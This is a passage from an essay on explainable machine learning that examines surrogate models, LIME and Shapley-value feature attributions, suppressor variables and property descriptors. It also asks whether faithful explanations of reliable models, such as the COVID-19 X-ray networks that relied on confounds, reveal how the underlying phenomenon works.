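Páez sets two conditions for a toy surrogate. It must approximate the model's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that its intended users can understand it. Someone understands a model, in Páez's sense, if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do with different inputs. One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a black box for predicting diabetes. People using the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people using a list of rules. Such studies are uncommon. A survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to an input would reverse a decision, found user studies in only 36.

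People can pass a test on the decision tree and still be wrong about the black box. It would be better to ask them to predict the black box's output from the tree, then compare their predictions with the actual output. This would test both whether people understand the tree and whether the tree matches the black box. Kim and colleagues tested their explanations of a game-playing program this way, using a language model instead of people.

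### Agreement with every recorded output

A "reasonable degree" of approximation is vague. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter standard, based on Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, in which a scientific theory only has to be right about what people can observe. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist, as long as the theory fits the observable phenomena. A "scientific theory of a black box" must agree with every recorded output, but it is not a claim about what happens inside.

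Such a theory consists of the records, a chosen family of readable models, procedures for building and revising a surrogate, the current surrogate, and enough documentation for an outsider to check and maintain it. If a new output contradicts the surrogate, the people in charge must revise it until it agrees with all the records again.

Müller and colleagues built one for a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes by age. Their surrogate consists of "boxes", each of which is a rule that gives a range for up to three measurements and a class for every animal within those ranges. The algorithm takes one animal at a time:

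1. It gets the network's class for the animal, and uses LIME to find the measurements that counted most in favour of that class. It keeps at most three.
2. It looks for the animal among the boxes that use exactly those measurements. If there are none, it makes one.
3. If the animal is in a box of the right class, nothing changes. If it is outside every box, the algorithm stretches a box of the right class to include it, or makes a new box if stretching would cause a conflict. If the animal is in a box of the wrong class, the algorithm breaks up that box and rehouses the animals in it.
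4. If two animals match on all the chosen measurements but belong to different classes, the algorithm allows one more measurement per rule and rebuilds everything from the records.

After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had 20 boxes and agreed with the network about every animal. Only 187 of them (4.5%) had required a change.

An algorithm could agree perfectly with the records by giving almost every animal its own box, so perfect agreement is not impressive in itself. The small number of boxes is more informative, but it may be largely due to LIME. The 20 boxes use 16 different combinations of measurements, so at least 12 combinations have only one box, and all the recorded animals in each box have the same class. For those combinations, knowing which measurements LIME selected is enough to know the class, and LIME selected them to explain a class that the network had already assigned. Looking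 up the box for a new animal requires running the network and LIME first, so the boxes alone cannot predict what the network will do.

Müller and colleagues' method also deliberately leaves open how the network works internally. Different sets of rules can fit the same records, and adding LIME's scores to the records eliminates some of them but does not show that any of the rest describes the network's procedure. The method also guarantees nothing about unrecorded outputs. Van Fraassen's standard is higher because it covers all observable phenomena, recorded or not. A surrogate that met this standard would match every output the black box ever gives and could therefore have replaced it, which raises Rudin's dilemma again.

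### Replacing the black box

A court or a bank can sometimes replace a complicated model with a simpler one, which physicists cannot do with a gas. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules produced by a learning algorithm. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Clerical errors are also less likely with a short list. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

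Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require organisations to report how accurate readable models are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the proposal as requiring the organisation to prove that no equally accurate readable model exists. In the talk *Don’t debug your black box, replace it*, Rudin (2019) warned that an explanation can leave people more confused than the black box alone.

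COMPAS is a weak example of a model too complex to read. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. Two of Páez's examples of toy surrogates are better evidence because their builders trained them on real outcomes, which makes them replacements rather than surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court, yet it matched a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used 64 features. The other is a short list of rules for predicting strokes, which did not do much worse than a random forest.

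All three readable models use tables of meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. Fleisher recommends surrogates when a readable model would be much less accurate. Replacing a model also doesn't explain the decisions it has already made. A defendant who stayed in jail because of a COMPAS score needs an explanation of COMPAS, not of the three rules that might have replaced it. People can sometimes replace a black box instead of explaining it, but that doesn't show that a surrogate could never explain it.

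If some two-question tree predicts harvests as well as the agronomist's network does, she can replace the network with a tree fitted directly to the harvests. If none does, the network has learned something that no two-question tree can express, so her two-question surrogate must leave out at least part of it. She would need a larger surrogate, or several local ones, to find out why the network predicts better.

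### Knowing where the surrogate is false

Sullivan points out that the gas law succeeds as an idealisation mainly because the people who use it know enough physics to know where it is false. They also have a theory of its errors. Physicists can write the behaviour of a real gas as

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\,\frac{n^2}{V^2} + \dots$$

where B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. The ideal law keeps only the 1, and the other terms show how far wrong it is at any given density. Nothing like this exists for a decision tree. A loan applicant who receives a chart from LIME usually has no idea when it stops being true, and Friedman and colleagues' experiments with brackets showed that a simplified network can match the original on familiar inputs and differ from it considerably on new ones.

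The developer of a surrogate can partly address this by publishing its fidelity separately for different kinds of input, such as wet and dry fields. Users would then know where the surrogate's outputs are unreliable, though not where it is wrong about what the model relies on.

Fleisher replies that scientists are in much the same position with other complex systems. They know about the evolution of bats only through models, and they trust the models that predict and explain well. He concedes that many current surrogates lack this kind of support, since LIME and SHAP often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. He claims only that a surrogate could, in principle, gain such support.

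Others defend surrogates for their usefulness. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation need not reproduce a model's exact reasoning to improve doctors' understanding of what the model does, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. But greater accuracy is poor evidence that the explanations are true. If a model is usually right, even a false explanation will improve a doctor's results if it persuades her to follow the model more often. Justification is more demanding, because a doctor who tells a patient that the model relied on blood pressure, when it relied on age, has given a false reason. The agronomist also needs to know what the network really relies on, because she plans to use that to decide what to investigate in wheat.

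## Explanations true to the model and explanations true to the data

Suppose the agronomist's network has learned to predict yield from rainfall alone, although her records also include nitrogen. Changing the nitrogen value then never changes the network's prediction. Nitrogen may still be associated with yield in the data, because wetter fields in her region tend to have more of it. In that case, knowing only a field's nitrogen level would allow a better prediction of its yield than knowing nothing about the field. An importance score for nitrogen therefore means little unless one knows whether it measures the network's use of nitrogen or the association between nitrogen and yield in the data.

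### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Imagine that the participants join one at a time, and pay each of them the amount by which the proceeds rise when they join. This amount depends on who has joined already, so take its average over every possible order. To explain a prediction, put the inputs in the place of the participants:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big]$$

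Here R runs through the n! orders of the n inputs, $S_R$ is the set of inputs that come before input i in that order, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

A network cannot run with inputs missing, so v(S) has to be an average over possible values of the unknown inputs. There are two common ways to choose those values. The marginal version draws them from all fields, whatever the known inputs are. The conditional version draws them only from fields that share the known values:

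$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call these the interventional and observational versions.

Let x₁ be rainfall and x₂ nitrogen, both measured in standard deviations from their averages and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The network computes h = x₁. For a field with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the averages are:

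| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The 0.8 comes from the fact that fields with nitrogen one standard deviation above average have rainfall 0.8 standard deviations above average. If rainfall is added first, it contributes 1 and nitrogen contributes 0 in both versions. If nitrogen is added first, it contributes 0 in the marginal version, leaving 1 for rainfall, and 0.8 in the conditional version, leaving 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives rainfall 1 and nitrogen 0 in the marginal version, and rainfall 0.6 and nitrogen 0.4 in the conditional version.

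The conditional scores depend on the network only through its predictions for real fields. If rainfall and nitrogen were perfectly correlated, a network that computed x₁ and one that computed x₂ would give the same prediction for every real field. The marginal scores would be (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second, but the conditional scores would be (0.5, 0.5) for both. If h is the optimal predictor f, the conditional average for any set of known inputs is the mean yield of fields with those values. The conditional scores then describe the data, and any other optimal predictor would have the same scores.

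### Choosing between the two versions

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the marginal version is right for explaining a model. They distinguish a field's true properties from the numbers entered into the program. Entering a different nitrogen figure does not change the rainfall figure, even if the two are correlated in real fields. To find out how an input affects the output, one should therefore fix some of the numbers and draw the others independently of them. The inventors of SHAP had proposed conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is itself the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop people from trying to bring it closer to the conditional average.

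Chen and colleagues reply that the choice depends on what one wants to explain. Their first test used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model with coefficients β and feature averages μ, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by β(x − μ), which is exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value.

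Their second, more informative test used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, and trained a lasso model to predict it. The lasso tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, and that gene may be the wrong one. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values spread the credit among correlated genes. A biologist choosing genes to test would rather have this list than one showing which genes the lasso happened to use. But some of the genes on it will be there only because they correlate with one of the 40.

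The conditional version can give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on the records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they also scored body mass index, which the model did not use, it received conditional credit. This would mislead anyone trying to find out what the model computes, but it could help an investigator who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for race.

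*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes practical drawbacks of both versions. The marginal version needs predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur, where the model's behaviour is untested. The conditional version needs a second model of how the inputs vary together. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the score so that users can see the model's behaviour and the effect of correlated inputs.

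More recent guidance mostly follows the same division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, recommends the marginal version for debugging and the conditional version for measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed data. It also lists "mechanism discovery" under the marginal version, which is reasonable if the mechanism is the model's, but for a mechanism in leukaemia cells, Chen and colleagues' experiment favours the conditional version.

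### Suppressor variables

The conditional version, though called "true to the data", can give credit to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a satellite reading of each field, x₁, is the sum of the field's yield and the haze in the air that day, and a second instrument measures the haze alone, x₂. (The reading, yield and haze are all measured from their averages.) Haze is unrelated to yield, but subtracting it from the reading gives the yield exactly, so the best possible predictor is h = x₁ − x₂. Statisticians call haze a suppressor variable here, because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

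For example, a field with a yield of 1 on a clear day, when the haze is −1, gives a reading of 0, which is average. The network correctly predicts a yield of 1. The marginal scores are 0 for the reading and 1 for the haze. If yield and haze both have a variance of 1, the conditional scores are 0.5 each, because neither input alone indicates an above-average yield, but together they determine the yield exactly. Both versions therefore give credit to haze, which is unrelated to yield.

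A linear surrogate for this network would be the same formula, x₁ − x₂. It would have perfect fidelity and accuracy, and it would correctly show what the network relies on. But an agronomist would be wrong to conclude from the −1 in front of haze that hazy fields yield less.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor may pick up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. Suppressors like the second sensor can also have the largest weights. In one example, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the mental state and the second almost none, yet the best linear classifier gives the second twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove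 the wrong tissue.

Their remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the satellite example, the output is the yield, so the covariance is 1 for the reading and 0 for the haze. Brain-imaging researchers use this correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

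Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many popular methods do with a suppressor in a simple classification problem. LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP all give it a non-zero score. The covariance method and a plot of the model's average prediction at each value of the input both give it zero. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier experimental study, notes that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between research fields.

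### Two questions about the data

Haze on its own has no association with yield, but among fields with the same satellite reading, more haze means less wheat. The question "Does this input matter?" is therefore ambiguous even when it is only about the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts importance measures by which of these associations they can establish. Each measure removes an input in some way and records how much the prediction error rises. Four of them are below, with the scores haze would get in the satellite example under squared error.

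| Measure | How it removes the input | What a non-zero score shows | Condition | Score for haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffles its values across all records | Association with the outcome | Input independent of the others among cases with the same outcome | 2 |
| Conditional importance | Redraws its values to fit the other inputs | Association given the other inputs | None on the model | 1 |
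| Leave one out | Retrains the model without it | Association given the other inputs | Optimal models | 0.5 |
| Leave one in | Compares a model with this input alone to a constant prediction | Association with the outcome | Optimal models | 0 |

Each of the last three scores is correct for the question it is used to answer. Permutation importance would be misleading here because its condition fails. Among fields with the same yield, the satellite reading still varies with the haze.

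A model can also use irrelevant inputs by accident. Ewald and colleagues simulated data in which x₂ was a nearly exact copy of x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. The linear model they trained contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is almost zero for every case in the data. Shuffling x₁ breaks this cancellation, which alone adds about 0.26 to a mean squared error of 0.01, so permutation importance ranks a useless input as important. The ranking is useful to an engineer, because the model would predict badly if x₁ and x₂ ever diverged, but it gives no information about the process that generated the data.

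In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose that, at minimum, an explanation method should give an input a non-zero score only if the input is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that methods need this property both for scientific discovery and for checking models. The claim about checking models seems too strong. An engineer who learns that the network relies on the haze instrument has learned something true, and will know what to repair if the predictions go wrong. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that the network must be faulty because haze does not affect wheat.

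The standard is also doubtful for science, because an input can have no association with the outcome on its own and still help determine it. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. The two coins together determine the outcome, though neither helps predict it alone. A method that met the standard would have to give both coins a score of zero.

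In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) look for a way to keep inputs like the coins and reject inputs like the haze. In one of their examples, doctors test for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected reading is therefore 125 both for a healthy patient who ate 100 grams and for a diabetic patient who ate nothing. At any given reading, more carbohydrate lowers the predicted risk, and its conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe's modified scores give carbohydrate no importance, but computing them requires knowing which variables cause which, and one can seldom learn that from data alone.

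### Representation by the whole model

Freiesleben and colleagues reject the sceptics' premise that people can learn from a model only if its parts stand for parts of the phenomenon, though they agree that the parts of an ordinary network do not stand for anything in particular.

They call a model elementwise representational if each of its variables, relations and parameters represents something in the phenomenon. In their school-grades example, the straight line predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 more (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91) for each extra point in Portuguese. Laura, the researcher in the example, can read the strength of the association directly from the slope, but her neural network has no such parameter.

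Freiesleben and colleagues are pessimistic about attempts to find meanings inside the network, and point to a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They propose treating only the whole network as a representation. A well-trained network h approximates the optimal predictor f, which describes how outcomes depend on inputs in the data. Laura can therefore use h to answer any question she could answer with f.

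A researcher who explains a model first has to be clear about her purpose. Someone who audits a model distrusts it and checks it against facts or norms they already accept. They can examine strange inputs and single weights, since either might reveal a fault. A scientist who wants to learn about the world trusts the model as a source of information, so she is interested only in properties that have a counterpart in the phenomenon. (Zhou made a similar distinction between extracting rules "for" a network and "using" one.) Freiesleben and colleagues blame much of the dispute over importance scores on confusing these two purposes. They also think scientists should audit first and trust the model only after several rounds of correction.

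### From a question to an answer with an error

Their procedure has five steps. Laura first turns her question into a mathematical quantity. She wants to know how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades, so she uses the mean mathematics grade of pupils whose Portuguese grade is p, or $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = p]$.

The second step is to check that the optimal predictor could answer the question. This is not obvious, because f takes in all of a pupil's attributes and her question mentions one. The tower rule, which says that an average of group averages is the overall average if each group has its proper weight, connects the two:

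$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = p] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\,\big|\, X_p = p\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_p = p\big]$$

Suppose that three-quarters of the pupils with 12 in Portuguese study hard and average 13 in mathematics, while the rest average 9. The mean for all pupils with 12 in Portuguese is then 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 9 = 12. To calculate it, Laura needs f and the distribution of the other attributes among pupils with that Portuguese grade. A marginal average, which is the average prediction when every pupil's Portuguese grade is set to 12, does not answer her question. It would be 11 if only half the pupils in the school study hard.

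Some questions fail at this step. An optimal classifier that outputs only "pass" or "fail" cannot show what share of pupils will pass. If every pupil has a 60% chance of passing, it outputs "pass" for all of them.

In the third step, Laura applies the same calculation to her network in place of f. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a calculation a property descriptor. It takes in a whole model and returns the answer to one question, and it must return the true answer when the model is optimal. It must also be continuous, so that a nearly optimal model gives a nearly correct answer. Writing Q for Laura's descriptor,

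$$Q[h](p) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(X) \mid X_p = p\big]$$

This is the plot of average predictions that gave zero for Wilming and colleagues' suppressor variable. Freiesleben and colleagues match other questions with other descriptors. For example, they use conditional Shapley values to describe an input's fair share in a single prediction. They found existing methods for six of the eight questions they listed.

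The fourth step is to estimate Q[h] from a finite number of pupils by averaging the network's predictions for those with each Portuguese grade. Few pupils have very low grades, so Laura adds copies of the records with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. She argues that grades vary this much with a pupil's form on the day and the teacher's marking. But a copy moved from 12 to 9 keeps the other attributes of a pupil with a 12, so wider shifts bring her curve closer to the marginal one.

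Last, she works out how wrong the answer might be. The total error has two parts:

$$\hat{Q}[h] - Q[f] = \underbrace{\big(Q[h] - Q[f]\big)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{\big(\hat{Q}[h] - Q[h]\big)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The estimation error comes from averaging over a limited number of pupils, and more pupils reduce it. The model error comes from using h instead of f. Laura can see how much h varies by training it again on resampled data and redrawing the curve. She finds most of the uncertainty is model error. The curve is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, and could be far off outside that range.

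Retraining shows how much the curve varies from one training set to another, but it cannot reveal an error that every trained network shares. The confidence intervals are correct only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the networks it would produce from many different training sets average out to f. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption. It is also unlikely to hold exactly, because most techniques for preventing overfitting add some bias to reduce variation. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

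However, averaging works in Laura's favour. For her descriptor,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q[h](X_p) - Q[f](X_p))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(h(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

so the curve's average squared error is never larger than the network's systematic error, and it can be much smaller. If the network predicts too much for some pupils with a given Portuguese grade and too little for others, the mistakes partly cancel.

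Software for the last step is becoming easier to find. *xplainfi* (2026) is an R package that combines feature importance with statistical inference. The 2026 revision of *Explainable AI needs formalization* also recommends starting from a question, in this case what users need to know. Unlike Laura's, its procedure includes testing the method on artificial data where the right answer is known.

### Why use a network at all?

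Laura could answer her question without a network by averaging the actual mathematics grades of pupils at each Portuguese grade. By the tower rule, this average estimates the same quantity as the average of the network's predictions for those pupils.

The network helps because its predictions leave out the noise in individual grades. As a rough calculation, suppose that the straight line's test error of 16.0 is the variance of mathematics grades among pupils with the same Portuguese grade, and that the network's error of 8.9 is all noise. The predictions then have a variance of 7.1 among those pupils. The standard error is 1.3 points for an average of ten actual grades and 0.8 for an average of ten predictions. If Laura also has the records of a hundred pupils who have not yet taken mathematics, averaging the network's predictions for them brings the standard error below 0.3. Adding pupils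 does not reduce the model error. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend the method when inputs are easy to collect and outcomes are not, and advise against it when something more reliable is available.

### Property descriptors and surrogates

A surrogate has to approximate all of a model's outputs, whereas a property descriptor answers one question about the model. Laura's curve is a property descriptor, but under squared error it is also the best possible surrogate that uses only the Portuguese grade. It is still a poor surrogate, because on the assumptions of the rough calculation it typically differs from the network's prediction for an individual pupil by √7.1, or about 2.7 grade points. This does not make it a faulty answer to Laura's question, because she did not ask about individual pupils.

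The agronomist's tree can also be read this way. The number at the end of each branch is the network's average prediction for the fields that reach it, so the tree estimates the mean yield of fields with less than 300 mm of rain and the mean yield of the others. In the example with four fields, these estimates were 3 and 6 tonnes. The true means were 3.5 and 5.5 in harvest A, and 2.5 and 6.5 in harvest B. Both estimates were off by half a tonne in each harvest, even though the tree's squared error on single fields was five times as large in harvest B. A surrogate can therefore be informative about groups of fields even when it predicts single fields poorly.

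This reading works only for surrogates fitted to real inputs, or to inputs drawn from the same distribution. LIME and TREPAN use made-up inputs. Averages over such inputs describe the model, which is useful to an auditor, but they are not averages over real cases.

The reading also requires that the network be nearly optimal for the fields in question and that next year's fields come from the same distribution as the old ones. Even then, it supports only claims about association, not about what makes wheat grow.

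## Whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation reveal how the phenomenon works

The agronomist wants to know what makes wheat grow, and associations alone cannot tell her. She might reason as follows:

1. The network h reliably predicts the phenomenon f.
2. The explanation g faithfully describes the network.
3. Therefore, g describes the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.

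Suppose a network makes good predictions about wheat in several regions, year after year, and tests with edited inputs confirm that it relies on rainfall. A researcher might then conclude that wheat relies on rainfall too. Oh's 2024 paper defends a similar way of learning from models. Two years later, Oh and Jin argued that the conclusion does not follow, however good the network and the explanation are.

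### Oh's defence of post-hoc explanation

Oh begins with human experts, who often decide well without being able to report accurately how. In studies by Bilalić and colleagues, what experts attended to often differed from the reasoning they described. People trust such experts because of their track record. Philosophers call this externalist justification, because it depends on the reliability of the process that produced a belief, not on reasons the believer can state. Oh argues that scientists can accept an opaque model on the same basis and explain it afterwards.

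Two ideas are meant to show how this produces knowledge. The first, "mediated understanding", comes from combining the model's behaviour, an explanation method, knowledge of the subject and empirical tests. For example, an explanation of a diagnostic network might give a large weight to a substance in the blood, suggesting a hypothesis about the disease that biologists can test. Their results then help them decide which parts of the model's behaviour to study next.

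The other idea, "bounded factivity", is truth within stated limits. An explanation that ignores small effects can still provide understanding if its users know where it departs from the truth. Oh compares this with Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people with limited time and information reasonably settle for good-enough decisions.

The comparison with experts gives Oh's argument less support than it needs. A doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to believe her next diagnosis, but not her account of how she reached it, and the studies Oh cites suggest that such accounts are often wrong. Scientists' justification for believing what an explanation implies about a disease has to come from the empirical tests.

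### Oh and Jin's argument

Oh and Jin point out that reliability and faithfulness concern different things. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and a good result is a reason to believe further predictions. They assess faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses the structure of the phenomenon, so even perfect results on both would not establish what that structure is. Even a complete account of a network's internal circuits would only describe the network better.

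The missing premise has to come from another source, and Oh and Jin list four: established theory, evidence from systems whose structure is known, mechanistic hypotheses that already have support, and experiments on the phenomenon. They add that scientists seem to know this already, since few would publish a claim about a mechanism just because a network relied on some feature.

They allow that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon could work, but hold that even this requires something beyond the explanation itself. Otherwise, nothing distinguishes features that matter to the phenomenon from accidents of the training data. The requirement is weak, because they hold that a claim meets it if it can be tested on the phenomenon, and almost any claim about rainfall and wheat can be tested that way.

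Despite their titles, the two papers do not contradict each other, because Oh's earlier defence already required empirical validation. The main change is in the role Oh gives explanation methods. In 2024 Oh described them as active participants in creating knowledge, and held that they remain valid even in fields with little theory. In 2026 Oh held that only outside evidence justifies claims about structure, and that without it a faithful explanation describes only an instrument. A field with little theory would then have to rely mostly on experiments. The later paper neither cites the earlier one nor uses its two central ideas, so it is unclear whether Oh still holds them.

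Oh and Jin support their argument with three cases, in which the model agrees with the phenomenon over a wider and wider range.

### A confound that fails in new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. They built two data sets from four public collections:

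| | Negative X-rays | Positive X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Data set I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from journal figures and websites |
| Data set II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Most of the published detectors had used data like data set I, where any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis. Such a difference is a confound, a feature correlated with the outcome for reasons unrelated to the disease.

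The main network was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network first trained to classify everyday photographs. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Networks trained on data set I did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on data set II. Networks trained on data set II also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the other data set. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted Valencian images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

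Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs as important to the network's output, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the small labels that distinguish left from right. To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more.

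The saliency maps therefore described the network correctly, but a marker has nothing to do with COVID-19. The maps highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so telling which mattered to the disease required knowledge of radiology.

This case does not fully test the inference, because the first premise was false. A network that fails in new hospitals is not reliable, even if it does well on test images from the old ones. Better data can also prevent some of these failures. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital contribute both positive and negative images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public data set, but not in three data sets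 that medical professionals had curated.

### A confound that holds wherever anyone can test

Some confounds carry over to new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' body positions differed between positive and negative images similarly in both data sets. When they moved the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about 700. Some of the accuracy that remained in new hospitals may therefore also have come from confounds.

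Oh and Jin imagine that patients' positioning correlates with their diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. A network that relies on positioning and one that relies on the lungs then make the same predictions and have identical test records. Testing another population does not help. If the correlation fails there, the confound is the kind that outside tests can detect, and if it holds, the records remain identical. Telling the networks apart would require a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. By assumption no such patient turns up, so someone has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike.

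The agronomist has the same problem if all her wet fields are rich in nitrogen and all her dry ones are poor in it:

| Field | Yield | Network using rainfall | Network using nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, little nitrogen | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wet, plenty of nitrogen | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wet, little nitrogen | unknown | 6 | 3 |

She could learn two things from a wet field with little nitrogen. The networks' predictions for it show what each network relies on. She can get these predictions by editing a record, and she would already have learned what they show from a faithful explanation. The field's yield shows what wheat needs, but somebody has to grow the wheat to measure it. Oh and Jin present the unusual patient as revealing what the model relies on, which is only the first of these two things. That is enough for X-rays, because doctors already know that COVID-19 damages lungs and does not depend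 on posture, but not for a scientist who hopes to discover which feature matters.

The X-ray case therefore partly supports the use of explanations. Tests in new hospitals could miss a network's reliance on positioning, but a saliency map might reveal it to a radiologist. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require such explanations before using a network.

### A perfect tracker that works differently

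Finally, suppose the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on no confound. Its internal workings could still be unlike the phenomenon's. For example, suppose wheat yield is simply water w times nitrogen n, in suitable units. One network might multiply them, while another computes

$$\frac{(w+n)^2 - (w-n)^2}{4}$$

which always gives the same answer. With w = 3 and n = 2, it is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A faithful description of this second network would report that it squares a sum and a difference, but nothing in a wheat plant does so. Both networks are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation.

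Oh and Jin argue that a scientist who happened to have the network that multiplies would reach a true conclusion about wheat only by luck. A scientist with the other network would have equally good scores for reliability and faithfulness but would reach a false conclusion, so the scores cannot justify the true one.

This standard is too strict for evidence in general. A positive result on a medical test that is right 99% of the time is evidence of disease, even though a few healthy people also test positive. Reliability could likewise be evidence that a network shares the phenomenon's structure, as in the no-miracles argument, if networks that share it predict reliably more often than networks that do not. A faithful explanation would then show what that structure probably is.

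Oh and Jin can reply that nobody knows how often either kind of network predicts reliably, and that such knowledge would also be outside information. Their argument establishes that the conclusion can be false when both premises are true, and that the two scores alone are not enough to determine how likely this is. It leaves open whether reliability is some evidence about structure.

### Durán's reliabilism

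In *Beyond transparency* (2025), the philosopher Juan Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see how. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that reliabilism seems to justify belief in the outputs of many accurate algorithms, but that supporters of computational reliabilism urge caution.

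Oh and Jin accept this account for predictions but reply that it does not extend to mechanisms. The agronomist may be justified in believing that a field will yield 6 tonnes without being justified in believing any claim about why it will.

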